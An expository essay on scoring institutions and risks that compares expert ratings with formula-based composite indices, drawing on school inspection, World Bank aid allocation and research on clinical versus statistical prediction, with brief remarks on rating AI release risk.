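# Expert Ratings and Combined Objective Metrics in Judging Institutions and AI Risk

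## Two ways of scoring an institution or a risk

Governments, lenders, regulators and companies score institutions to compare them and act on the comparison. Schools get inspection grades, banks get risk ratings, countries are ranked on corruption or democracy, and AI companies rate how dangerous a new model might be before they release it. Nearly all of these scores come from one of two procedures, or a blend of them. In the first, an expert looks at the evidence and picks a level on a scale, such as "good" or "high risk". In the second, someone records several separate facts and a fixed rule combines them into one figure.

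*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the earliest direct comparison of informal and formal prediction to a 1928 study published by the Illinois State Board of Parole, which tested how well each predicted the conduct of released prisoners. Rule-based scores have multiplied since then, especially for countries. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's research centre, cites a 2006 review that listed more than 160 such scores for countries.

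### One school, scored twice

Suppose an inspector spends two days at Millbrook, a secondary school. She sits in on lessons, reads pupils' work, talks to the staff and grades the school "good". Her grade is an *expert rating*, a score that a knowledgeable person gives on a scale whose levels need judgement to apply. She has to decide how much weak maths teaching a "good" school can have, because the grade itself doesn't specify this. If Millbrook's head teacher filled in the same form, the result would be a *staff rating*, an expert rating by people who work in or for the organisation being judged, or who answer for its results. They usually know the most about the organisation and have the most to lose from a bad grade.

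England's schools inspectorate, Ofsted, used to give each school a one-word overall grade. Under its *Education inspection framework* (2025), in use since November 2025, inspectors instead grade areas such as achievement, inclusion and leadership separately, on five levels from "urgent improvement" to "exceptional", and mark safeguarding as met or not met.

Now suppose a clerk who has never seen Millbrook takes ten facts from its registers, accounts and personnel files. The clerk's office set a threshold for each fact before seeing the records, and the school earns a point for each fact on the right side of its threshold.

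| Recorded fact | Millbrook | Needed for a point | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions that pupils attended | 93.1% | 94% or more | 0 |
| Pupils passing English and maths at 16 | 68% | 65% or more | 1 |
| Pupils who left for another school during the year | 4% | 5% or fewer | 1 |
| Teachers who resigned during the year | 22% | 15% or fewer | 0 |
| Lessons with a teacher qualified in the subject | 88% | 85% or more | 1 |
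| Suspensions per 100 pupils | 6 | 8 or fewer | 1 |
| Vacant teaching posts on 1 October | 3 | 1 or none | 0 |
| Leavers in work or study six months later | 95% | 94% or more | 1 |
| Auditor approved the accounts | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Fire-safety checks took place on time | Yes | Yes | 1 |

Each row is an *objective indicator*, a recorded fact on which two competent observers should agree. The total, 7 out of 10, is a *composite*, a single score calculated from several items by a fixed rule. The OECD handbook uses "indicator" more loosely, for any quantitative or qualitative measure derived from observed facts, so a composite in the OECD's sense can include expert ratings.

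### Collecting, item scoring and combining

Arguments about "experts versus metrics" tend to conflate three steps. First, someone collects information about Millbrook. Then a person or a rule turns that information into scores on particular items, such as a point for attendance or a mark out of five for teaching. Finally, a person or a rule combines the item scores into a single result.

Any one of these steps can be done by judgement and the others by rule. The inspector used judgement throughout when she chose which lessons to watch, decided what each one was worth and weighed everything in her head. If she had given an overall grade based only on the clerk's ten facts, she would have been combining objective indicators by judgement. If she had instead marked teaching, behaviour, leadership and so on from 1 to 5 and left the clerk to add up the marks, the items would have been expert ratings,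 combined mechanically. Structured ratings that are added up by a formula are very common, and neither "subjective" nor "objective" describes them well.

The clerk's method has plenty of judgement in it too, though most of it happened before the clerk started work. Someone chose these ten facts and left out others. Someone put the attendance line at 94%; at 93%, Millbrook would have scored 8. Someone also decided that every fact should count equally. In general a composite of this kind has the form

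score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀

where each x is an item score and each w is the weight that the designer gives it. With equal weights Millbrook earns 70% of the available points. If exam passes and leavers' destinations count three times as much as the other facts, it earns 11 points out of 14, or 79%. If attendance, resignations and vacancies count triple instead, it earns 7 out of 16, or 44%. The facts have not changed at all.

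The OECD handbook compares composites to mathematical models, whose construction depends more on the modeller's craftsmanship than on universally accepted scientific rules. One of its worked examples, a United Nations index of countries' technological achievement, takes logarithms of the figures for telephones and electricity, so that each further gain adds less to the score once a country has a lot of both. This reflects a reasonable view of how technology spreads, but it is a judgement about how to score the items. For a later composite built from survey questions, an expert group advised the OECD on the variables and the weights.

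The handbook also quotes a description of two camps. One camp thinks a single summary figure can capture something real and is very useful for getting politicians' attention. The other would stop at the list of separate indicators, because it regards any set of weights as arbitrary. Ofsted faced the same choice with expert ratings, and it replaced its one overall grade with a card of separate grades.

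Expert ratings can also include fixed rules. In Ofsted's framework, an area can reach "strong standard" only if it meets all the expected standards and all the strong ones. Inspectors need judgement to decide whether a school meets a given standard, but excellence on one standard cannot make up for failure on another. In Millbrook's composite, by contrast, a point for the accounts offsets a missing point for attendance.

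Two examples from Grove and Meehl show how much the mixture of judgement and mechanical scoring can vary. For the Illinois study, the sociologist Burgess took 21 objective factors, including the nature of the crime, the prisoner's age and the number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. This is about as close to a pure composite as anyone gets, yet it still relied on expert opinion for the direction in which each factor pointed. In 1941 Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Its items ranged from nearly factual ones, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, to highly interpretive psychiatric impressions. The weights were also set by judgement, guided by earlier studies, and only the final sum was mechanical.

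Grove and Meehl distinguish the judge from the formula by how each combines data about a person. With either method, those data may include interviewers' ratings and nurses' notes as well as test scores. Comparing the two methods therefore tests ways of combining information. It does not directly test whether recorded facts make better inputs than opinions, though the two questions are easy to confuse.

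The World Bank runs a mixed method on a much larger scale. Its International Development Association (IDA) gives grants and cheap loans to the world's poorest countries, and Bank staff rate each country on 16 criteria. The World Bank's *IDA Resource Allocation Index* groups the criteria into four clusters: economic management (A), structural policies (B), social inclusion and equity (C), and public sector management and institutions (D). Although Bank employees produce them, these are expert ratings and not staff ratings, because the employees are judging governments and not their own organisation. A formula then takes over. As the World Bank's *IDA Country Performance Ratings* gives it, with reference to the funding round known as IDA20,

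country performance = 0.24 × (clusters A to C) + 0.68 × (cluster D) + 0.08 × (portfolio performance)

where the last term is a rating of IDA's existing projects in the country. Take an invented country with 3.5 on clusters A to C, 3.0 on cluster D and 4.0 on its projects. Its result is 0.84 + 2.04 + 0.32 = 3.20. An extra half point on cluster D would add 0.34, while an extra half point on the other three clusters together would add only 0.12. So the staff's opinion of a country's public administration matters far more than their opinion of its economic policy, and the reason lies in the weights.

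### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how consistent a score stays when the rater, the day or the sample of items changes. *Validity*, or accuracy, is how closely a score follows what it is meant to measure.

A second inspector at Millbrook, or the same inspector on a different day, might have given a lower grade. Grades that vary for reasons unrelated to the school's quality cannot track that quality closely, so poor reliability limits validity. The composite should vary less when the rater changes, because two clerks using the same registers should both arrive at 7. It is more sensitive to the choice of items. Ten other sensible facts might have given Millbrook a 5, but this unreliability tends to go unnoticed because hardly anyone draws up a second list.

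High reliability, however, does not guarantee validity. Suppose that Millbrook's true standard is level 2 on a four-level scale. Ten inspectors visit and give it 3, 3, 3, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 3. They agree well, but their average of 3.0 is a whole level too high because they all watched lessons that the teachers had rehearsed. This is *shared bias*, an error that many raters make in the same direction. Averaging reduces errors that point in different directions because they partly cancel, but it does not remove shared bias, however many inspectors watch the same rehearsed lessons.

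Counts can be just as systematically wrong. An attendance register shows exactly how many pupils were in the room, but not whether they learned anything. The problem is often *coverage*, the share of the concept that the chosen items capture. Most parents would include kindness and good teaching in their idea of a good school, but none of Millbrook's ten facts is about kindness. The OECD handbook warns that composites may lead to inappropriate policies when their builders ignore aspects of performance that are hard to measure. An inspector could notice unrecorded bullying in a corridor, though she might also miss it or give it the wrong weight.

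Statisticians can repair some of these faults with a *measurement model*, a statistical model that estimates a hidden quantity from many ratings or items while allowing for differences between raters or items. A simple version for inspectors would be

grade = quality of the school + leniency of the inspector + chance error

If one inspector regularly grades lower than her colleagues at schools they have all visited, the model attributes the gap to her strictness and adjusts her other grades upwards. The same idea applies to items. A point that nearly every school earns, such as the one for approved accounts, carries less information than a point that few schools earn. But the model relies on comparing inspectors with each other, so it cannot correct a bias they all share. If every inspector is one level too generous, the grades are the same as they would be if the inspectors were neutral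 and the schools one level better, and no calculation on the grades alone can separate the two cases.

### The missing criterion

Checking whether "good" or 7 out of 10 is nearer the truth requires a *criterion*, an independent measurement to compare with the rating or composite. For parole, a natural criterion is whether a released prisoner breaks the terms, which is known within a few years. The Illinois study had 3,000 such cases. A criterion also settles the argument over weights. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes calls a linear model "proper" when its weights make the composite the best possible predictor of some criterion. Without a criterion, no weights are best in this sense, and someone has to choose them by judgement.

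Millbrook has no comparable check. Exam results are already part of the composite, so checking against them would partly compare the composite with itself. Former pupils' earnings are only available twenty years later, and they depend on family and the local economy as well as on the school. A survey of parents would be another set of ratings.

Even an apparent outcome may be another opinion. In Wittman's study, therapy staff met to decide how far each patient had recovered. Grove and Meehl think this judgment was probably contaminated in a way that made the psychiatric staff's pretreatment forecasts look more accurate. The World Bank's evaluators have a related problem with the International Development Association (IDA). Their review plan, *Evaluation of the International Development Association Country Allocation System* (2026), proposes to test whether money reaches countries with better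 performance and greater needs. The evaluators concede that they cannot fully test whether allocating it this way produces larger gains in development.

A common substitute is to check how the score correlates with other published indicators, which the OECD handbook recommends as a step in building any composite. The check is worth doing, but two indexes can correlate because they draw on the same sources or because their makers hold the same assumptions.

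Rare catastrophes are even harder to score. Suppose one assessor puts the chance of a disaster at 1% a year, another puts it at 0.1%, and twenty years pass without one. The probability of that is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, on the first estimate and 0.999²⁰, or about 98%, on the second. The twenty years therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.2, although the estimates differ tenfold. This calculation also assumes that the danger stays constant, which is a poor assumption for a technology that changes every few months. People who rate such risks usually rely on near misses and smaller accidents, but they must again use judgement to decide how much those reveal about a large accident.

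### What depends on the choice

Scores of both kinds influence how large sums of money are allocated. According to the World Bank's *Resource Management*, a country's performance is the main factor in dividing IDA's funds among 78 eligible countries, and the calculation also includes population and income per head. The allocation based on this formula is US$58.1 billion in IDA's 21st funding round, by the figures in the World Bank evaluation plan. One of the plan's stated assumptions is that the indicators adequately capture needs and performance. The plan leaves the 16 criteria to a separate review, in which the Bank is considering new criteria and a new way of scoring them.

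A poor inspection result can change who runs a school in England or lead to its closure. Under the Department for Education's *Support and intervention in schools* (2026), when Ofsted puts a school in one of its two categories of concern, ministers can order a local-authority school to become an academy, which is a state school run by a trust, or move an existing academy to a different trust. Until this year the law required an academy order for local-authority schools in such cases, but officials now have discretion. The guidance also lists a power to close local-authority schools that are eligible for intervention. For schools with less serious problems, it applies a fixed rule to inspectors' judgements. A school counts as "stuck", for instance, if its leadership and governance grade is "needs attention" and its previous inspection also placed it below "good" or the equivalent.

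Consequences this large give people a motive for *gaming*, which means raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure. Millbrook could rehearse its lessons before the inspector comes. It could also persuade its weakest pupils to leave before the exams, though the item on departures might reveal some of that.

An AI company deciding whether to release a model has to choose between the same procedures, with less evidence to check them against. If its own researchers rate the danger, the ratings come from people whose employer earns money from the release. If a rule combines the results of safety tests, the score depends on how much the tests cover and on nobody having trained the model to pass them. A danger score that is too high may delay a useful product by some months, while one that is too low may lead the company to release a model it cannot recall, particularly if outsiders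 can download and copy it.

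## Why many items can beat one judgement, and when they do not

An inspector's grade for Millbrook depends on how good the school is and also on the mistakes she makes in judging it. A simple model writes the grade as a sum:

rating = truth + shared bias + individual noise

Here truth is the school's real standard, and individual noise is the error peculiar to one inspector on one day.

If every inspector rates every school half a level too high, the schools still come out in the right order. A bias that inspectors share can distort the ranking only if it differs from school to school, for instance because some schools rehearse their lessons and others don't, or because every inspector has heard that a certain school is excellent. The examples below involve this kind of varying bias.

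### Averaging

Start with no shared bias at all. Let the true standard vary between schools with a variance of 1, and let the noise in a single grade have a variance of 1.5. The reliability of one grade is then 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4, so real differences between schools account for 40% of the variation in grades. The average of n grades keeps all of the true variance but only 1/n of the noise, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from 1910, expresses this in terms of reliability:

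ρₙ = nρ₁ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ₁)

Here ρ₁ is the reliability of one rating and ρₙ is the reliability of the average of n ratings. The average grade from five inspectors has a reliability of 2/2.6 = 0.77, and the average from ten has a reliability of 4/4.6 = 0.87. If the errors are independent, these figures also equal the squared correlation between the average grade and the truth, so they measure validity as well as reliability.

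The same arithmetic applies to items. If a ten-item questionnaire has a reliability of 0.6, then 25 items of the same sort should reach 2.5 × 0.6/(1 + 1.5 × 0.6) = 0.79. This is the basic reason many crude items can do better than one careful judgement, since their total can be mostly signal even when each item is mostly noise.

Textbooks usually derive the Spearman–Brown formula for "parallel" items, which are equally good and interchangeable. Ellis and Sijtsma (2024), in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, prove that weaker conditions are enough. If a test maker draws items at random from a large pool and their errors are uncorrelated, reliability almost always approaches 1 at the rate the formula gives as the test gets longer, even when the items measure several things. However, Ellis and Sijtsma found in simulations that the formula can overestimate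 the reliability of short tests that mix several dimensions.

Scores for institutions often break both conditions. The designer of an index rarely draws items at random from everything that matters, and mostly uses facts that someone already records. Adding more of these facts to a school's score measures only the recorded part of the school more exactly. Errors are also correlated when one person answers all the items. An inspector who likes the head teacher may mark teaching, behaviour and leadership all a little high, so her ten marks do not contain ten independent errors.

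### Ten raters against an exact index

Different inspectors are unlikely to make fully independent mistakes either, since they have the same training and read the same files before a visit. Suppose that, of the error variance of 1.5, 0.45 is shared by all inspectors and 1.05 is specific to each one. The squared correlation between a single grade and the truth is still 1/2.5 = 0.4. The average of ten inspectors' grades has a variance of 1 + 0.45 + 0.105 = 1.555, so its squared correlation with the truth is 1/1.555 = 0.64, compared with 0.87 if their errors were independent.

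Comparing the inspectors with each other will not reveal the problem, because the truth and the shared bias both make them agree. The apparent reliability of their average is 1.45/1.555 = 0.93. The shared bias raises this figure even though it makes the panel less accurate.

We can compare this panel with an index that has no random error but omits part of what it should measure. Suppose a school's standard is the sum of two uncorrelated parts, teaching and care of pupils, each with a variance of 0.5. The clerk's index measures teaching perfectly and ignores care, so its squared correlation with the whole standard is 0.5.

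| Score | Apparent reliability | Squared correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Average of two | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Average of five | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Average of ten | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Average of an unlimited number | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Exact index of half the concept | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The index does better than one inspector, roughly as well as two and clearly worse than ten. Extra inspectors remove noise, and most of the benefit comes from the first five. They cannot raise the panel above 0.69, because they all share the same bias. To do better, the panel would need people who make different mistakes, perhaps because they come from other organisations or rely on other sources. A second clerk would not improve the index, which needs items on the care of pupils.

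The numbers are invented, and modest changes to them reverse the result. If 1.05 of the inspectors' error variance were shared and only 0.45 were individual, one inspector would still score 0.4, but ten would score only 0.48, and no panel of any size would match the index. An index that covered 70% of the concept would score 0.70, slightly more than an unlimited panel in the original example.

An incomplete index also works better when the part it measures is correlated with the part it misses. If the quality of teaching and the quality of pastoral care have a correlation of 0.5 across schools, an exact index of teaching alone has a squared correlation of 0.75 with the two combined. Gaming can destroy this advantage, because a head teacher who takes staff away from pastoral care to raise the teaching score weakens that correlation.

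The two scores can also be combined. In the original example, the index and the ten inspectors together reach 0.74 with the best possible weights, provided that the inspectors' errors are unrelated to either part of the standard. Combining them helps because the inspectors see some of the care that the clerk leaves out.

### Weighting the items

Dawes concludes from comparisons of judges with formulas that experts are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. If he is right, a rule should combine the information, and someone has to choose that rule.

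The simplest way to combine items is to weight them equally. In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) describes scoring every item so that higher is better, putting the items on a common scale and adding them up. This assumes that the designer knows which direction is good for each item and that no item deserves vastly more weight than the others.

It is easy to neglect putting items on a common scale. A point that 98% of schools earn has a standard deviation of 0.14, while a point that half of them earn has one of 0.5, so the second does far more to separate schools even though both carry the same weight. Correlations between items also affect how much each one influences the result. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) compares the stated weights of six indices, including two university rankings, with each item's actual influence on the result. It reports that in most cases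 no set of positive weights would have given the items their stated importance.

Regression uses cases where the criterion is already known to find the weights that predict it with the smallest squared error. This assumes that there are enough cases, that future cases will resemble them and that the criterion is sound. If the criterion is a panel's rating, the regression will reproduce whatever part of the panel's shared bias the items can predict. A variant that Dawes calls bootstrapping fits the weights to one expert's past ratings and then uses the formula in her place. This removes her day-to-day noise but keeps her consistent mistakes.

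Factor models and item response models need no criterion. A factor model treats each item as a multiple of one hidden trait plus an error, and it gives more weight to items that move closely with the rest. An item response model does something similar for yes-or-no items. In a common version, the probability that a school earns a point is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the school's hidden standard, b is the difficulty of the point and a is how sharply the item separates good schools from bad ones. With a = 2, a school one unit above the difficulty level earns the point 88% of the time, and a school one unit below it earns the point 12% of the time. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which places AI models on a single scale, uses a model of this family. Simple versions of both models assume that nothing except the hidden trait makes the items move together, so they mistake shared bias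 for part of the trait.

Bayesian updating starts from a prior probability and revises it with each answer. Suppose one school in five is failing, so the odds are 1 to 4. Heavy staff losses occur at 60% of failing schools and 20% of others, which multiplies the odds by 3. Unfilled posts occur at 50% of failing schools and 25% of others, which multiplies them by 2. A school with both problems has odds of 6 to 4, or a 60% chance of failing. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so this is another weighted sum. American officials used the approach to score hamlets in the Vietnam War. The approach assumes that someone knows these percentages and that each answer is separate evidence. If the unfilled posts are the ones the departing staff left, the second multiplication counts the same fact twice, and the right answer is 43%.

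### Why equal weights do so well

Wainer gives two reasons why equal weights hold up so well on new cases. Weights fitted to data do better than equal weights on the cases used for fitting, but some of that advantage comes from fitting accidents of the sample. Equal weights are not estimated from the data, so they avoid this problem, and a few unusual cases cannot distort them.

Dawes reprints results from a 1974 paper that he wrote with Corrigan. The figures below are correlations with the outcome.

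| Outcome | Cases | Items | Equal weights | Regression, fitted cases | Regression, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois graduate students' first-year grades | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Professors' ratings of Oregon graduate students | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

With the two small samples of students, the regression was much less accurate on new cases than on the cases used to fit it, and it predicted worse than equal weights. With 861 patients, its accuracy did not drop on new cases, and it predicted much better than equal weights. Dawes says regression may need as many as 15 or 20 cases per item before it does better than equal weights. At that ratio, a ten-item index of countries would need 150 to 200 countries with a known true value, which is most or all of the countries in the world.

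Wainer thinks unequal weights are rarely worthwhile, even in large samples. He disagrees with Einhorn and Hogarth, who would give up equal weights once a large sample shows that the true weights differ. The patients' results favour Einhorn and Hogarth.

Equal weights can also work well because small errors in a weight reduce accuracy only slightly. If the right weight for a single standardised predictor is 0.9, using any weight between 0.8 and 1.0 loses at most 1% of the outcome's variance. Wainer tries to generalise this to uncorrelated predictors whose true weights lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. He gives each a weight of 0.5 and calculates an expected loss of 1/96 of the variance per predictor. However, he does not divide by the width of the interval, so the correct figure is 1/48.

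Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, found a more serious fault in the theorem. Its assumptions can hold for at most three predictors, because an uncorrelated predictor with a weight of 0.5 explains a quarter of the variance, and four of them would explain all of it.

The case for equal weights survives this criticism, but only under certain conditions. Rozeboom derives an approximation for the squared correlation between an equally weighted score and an unequally weighted score from the same items:

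1 / (1 + v²(1 − α))

Here v is the standard deviation of the unequal weights divided by their mean, and α is Cronbach's alpha, the usual statistic for how consistent a set of items is. Alpha is 0 for uncorrelated items and approaches 1 as they become more consistent. Giving triple weight to Millbrook's exam passes and leavers' destinations makes v² about 0.33. If the ten facts are uncorrelated across schools and vary equally, the two versions of the score have a squared correlation of 0.75. If alpha is 0.8, the squared correlation is about 0.94. The choice of weights then hardly affects the ranking as a whole, though individual schools may still change position.

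Weights matter most when items are negatively correlated. Dawes notes that X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated. If X and Y correlate at −0.8, the two sums do not correlate.

### Items that reflect a trait and items that make it up

Whether the items in a good index need to correlate depends on how they relate to the concept the index measures.

Some items are *reflective*, meaning that a hidden trait causes them. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, illustrate this with perceived health, using a 1991 survey of 483 Americans. Feeling healthy leads people to rate their health highly and to say they are satisfied with it. The survey also asked about hospital stays, periods of disability and illnesses that needed a doctor. Bollen and Bauldry prefer to treat these as causes of perceived health, because a hospital stay, for example, changes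 how healthy a person feels.

Items that produce or make up the concept are *formative*. The standard example is socioeconomic status. *Formative and Reflective Models* points out that a person who finishes college gains status even if her job, income and neighbourhood stay the same.

Bollen and Bauldry divide formative items into causal and composite indicators. Causal indicators influence a real variable, which may also have causes that nobody measured. Composite indicators add up to a score by definition and need not share a concept. Millbrook's 7 out of 10 is a composite because it is the sum of its points. Calling it "school quality" is misleading because quality depends on other things too.

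Reflective items should correlate, since they have a common cause, and an item that doesn't correlate with the rest probably measures something else. Formative items need not correlate, since a school can be good at fire safety and bad at maths, and both facts still count. In *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies*, an expert panel agreed that internal consistency, the property that alpha describes, has a clear meaning only for reflective items that measure a single construct. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* (Kruasom, 2026) recommends other evidence for formative items, such as how well they cover the concept and how the score changes when one is left out.

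Choosing items for their consistency can make a score much less accurate. Imagine ten items, five on teaching and five on care of pupils, with correlations of 0.8 within each group and zero between the groups. Alpha, the usual measure of consistency, is 0.85 for the whole set. If a designer deletes the five items on care, alpha rises to 0.95. But if teaching and care matter equally to a school's quality, the squared correlation between the score and true quality falls from 0.95 to 0.48. The score now covers only teaching, much like the clerk's half-index.

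Even for reflective items, correlation is weak evidence of validity. Kruasom warns that items can correlate because they share wording or a method of collection. An inspector's general impression of a school can also make the school's ratings on different items correlate.

Indexes of institutions are often at least partly formative, which makes their weights harder to defend. Their items may be only loosely correlated, so the choice of weights can change the ranking a good deal. Factor models cannot supply the weights because they assume reflective items, and regression needs a criterion to predict. Without a criterion, the weights have to come from judgement.

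### Judgement in the weights

The expert who designs an index chooses its items and weights, so critics can argue that the index is only an expert rating with arithmetic added. But the designer makes these choices once, normally before seeing how a particular school will score, and can publish them. An inspector makes similar choices again at every school and may not be able to say afterwards what they were.

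Writing the choices down can also show people what they disagree about. Dawes describes a 1974 dispute in Denver, where the police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets and civil liberties groups objected. Both sides argued about particular bullets and brought in ballistics experts. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve. They said it should stop an attacker from firing back, avoid serious injury and avoid harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each of these aims.

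The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. The bullet that scored highest stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it. Dawes adds that for all but eight of the bullets, some other bullet was at least as good on both stopping power and harm and better on one. Any reasonable weights would have put one of those eight first, so the disagreement over weights mattered less than it had seemed.

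Published weights also let anyone test how much they matter. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), a preprint that scores how prepared countries are for the possibility of sentient AI, reports several tests. Moving the two largest category weights, each 20%, up or down by five percentage points kept the rank correlation with the original ranking above 0.99. Equal weights gave a correlation of 0.995, and one country or territory changed tier. Replacing the ordinary average with a geometric one, which penalises uneven results, gave a correlation of 0.982 and moved countries and territories by an average of 1.13 ranks. The penalty can be large for a single case. For example, scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50 and a geometric average of 30.

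These results show that the ranking does not depend on the exact weights, but the test was fairly weak. Equal weighting gives each of the six categories 16.7%, which is close to the 20% that the two largest had originally. Every version also used the same category scores, so an error in those scores would affect all of them. *Ratings and rankings* describes a more demanding procedure that also varies how missing data are treated and drops or adds items. Outsiders can apply it to an index someone else built.

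A rule fixed in advance also repeats any mistake in it. If the designer gives pastoral care too little weight, the score undervalues it at every school, every year, whereas an inspector who undervalues it at one school may get it right at the next, and a colleague may disagree with her. Varying the weights can show whether this choice affects the ranking, but not how much pastoral care ought to count.

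## Contests between judges and formulas

Unlike a judgment about how much pastoral care ought to count, a prediction that a prisoner will break parole or a borrower will default can be checked against what happens later. Researchers can give the same file to a judge and to a formula, wait for the outcome and see which prediction came closer. Psychologists call a prediction *clinical* when a person combines the facts in her head, and *statistical* or *mechanical* when a fixed rule combines them.

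In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 early contests between judges and formulas. In every one the formula did at least as well as the judges, although many of the equations were far from the best possible. In a typical example from 1943, Sarbin asked college counsellors to predict students' grades from interviews, test scores and school records. His equation had only two variables, according to Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) report in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* that, in a group of 73 students, the equation's predictions correlated with actual grades at 0.45 and the counsellors' at 0.35. In another group of 89, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.69.

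### How often the formula won

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled 136 studies that compared judges with formulas in predicting health and human behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Vrieze (2016), in the university lecture notes *Clinstix*, reports that the formula was clearly better in 63 of the studies, the judges were clearly better in 8, and neither was clearly better in 65. Grove and colleagues found that, depending on the analysis, the formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of studies and the judges in 6% to 16%. Meehl's later summary, that judges did better in no more than 5%, is therefore slightly too favourable to the formulas.

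Judges and formulas tied in nearly half the contests, so a judge who is replaced by a formula was not necessarily doing the job badly. But a clerk can apply a formula in minutes, which is a reason to use the formula when the two tie. More training and experience did not measurably help the judges. The formulas' advantage was larger when the evidence included an interview (0.20 on the review's scale) than when it did not (0.07). According to Vrieze, the only consistent feature of the judges' eight wins was that the judges had more information than the formula.

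Ægisdóttir and colleagues found a similar result for mental health practitioners in 2006. They took 92 comparisons from 67 studies published over 56 years. In the 48 comparisons that met their strictest standards, formulas were 13% more accurate than practitioners. The gain varied with the kind of prediction, the type of formula and the amount of information available to each.

Kuncel and colleagues studied hiring and university admissions, where an organisation has to judge people on many kinds of evidence. They found 25 samples in 17 studies and matched the information available to experts and formulas as closely as they could. The experts always had the information used in the formula, and often had more. The table shows the average correlation between each method's predictions and the outcome.

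| Outcome | Samples | Experts | Formula, best weights | Formula, new applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Promotion and advancement | 5 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 2 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| University grades | 6 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The "best weights" column estimates how well a formula would predict if its designer knew the ideal weights. The last column is the stricter test, because it allows for the loss of accuracy on new cases. There, the formula's advantage disappears for advancement and for the mixed academic outcomes but stays large for job performance. Kuncel and colleagues calculate that a moderately selective employer who lets experts combine the evidence loses about a quarter of the improvement in hiring that the evidence could have brought.

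Before correction for overfitting, the formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception is a 1964 study of 38 graduate students, in which faculty ratings correlated at 0.74 with later achievement and the formula at 0.54. The faculty had a measure of the students' achievement that the formula did not include.

Even the better method, with a correlation of 0.44, explains only 19% of the variation in job performance, compared with 8% for the method with a correlation of 0.28. Job performance here usually means a supervisor's rating, so both methods were predicting what a supervisor would think of the employee.

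Doctors may be a more serious exception. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* compared rules for diagnosing disease with doctors on how many patients each cleared and how many sick people each wrongly cleared. The rules did not consistently outperform doctors on either measure. The review was stricter than many earlier ones because it excluded studies in which the doctor and the rule had assessed different patients, or the same patients at different times. Diagnosis also differs from most of Meehl's contests. The doctor judges a condition that already exists, with the patient in front of her, and usually learns fairly soon whether she was right. A parole board waits years to learn whether it was right about the prisoners it released, and never learns how those it refused would have behaved.

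### Why judges lose accuracy

Psychologists analyse these contests with the *lens model*, which treats the judge as seeing the outcome through a set of recorded facts. It splits her accuracy, meaning the correlation between her predictions and the outcome, into parts:

accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

Rₑ is how well the best weighted sum of the facts predicts the outcome. G is how similarly the judge's usual weights and the best weights rank cases. Rₛ is how consistently she applies her usual weights, and C measures any valid insight that no weighted sum captures.

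If Rₑ is 0.6, G is 0.8, Rₛ is 0.7 and C is zero, the judge's accuracy is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34. If a clerk works out her usual weights from her past ratings and applies them the same way every time, Rₛ rises to 1 and accuracy to 0.48. Perfect weights, applied just as consistently, would raise accuracy to 0.60. The judge's inconsistency might reflect good reasons for treating some cases differently. Those reasons would raise C, which would have to reach about 0.25 for her to match the clerk. Kuncel and colleagues cite a 2008 review that found C was typically zero or very small.

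A formula that imitates a judge should usually predict better than the judge. Lewis Goldberg tested this in 1970 with 29 judges who had tried to distinguish psychosis from neurosis using the personality profiles of 861 patients. He fitted a formula to the judges' diagnoses. According to Vrieze, the formula did better than the judges on new data.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, collected many more such tests, leaving out those in which the judges could learn from feedback. They list the gain from replacing the judges with a model of them for 39 tasks in medicine, business, education and psychology. The model was better in 28, worse in 10 and level in one, and the median gain was only 0.04. When 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 large companies had gone bankrupt, models of the officers did better by 0.03. When three loan officers judged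 whether firms could repay a loan, the gain was 0.09 for big firms and 0.02 for small ones. Some of the models' worst results came from tasks in which psychologists and students estimated people's IQ from inkblot tests. Overall, the models helped more when the criterion was an objective fact than when it was a test score or somebody's opinion.

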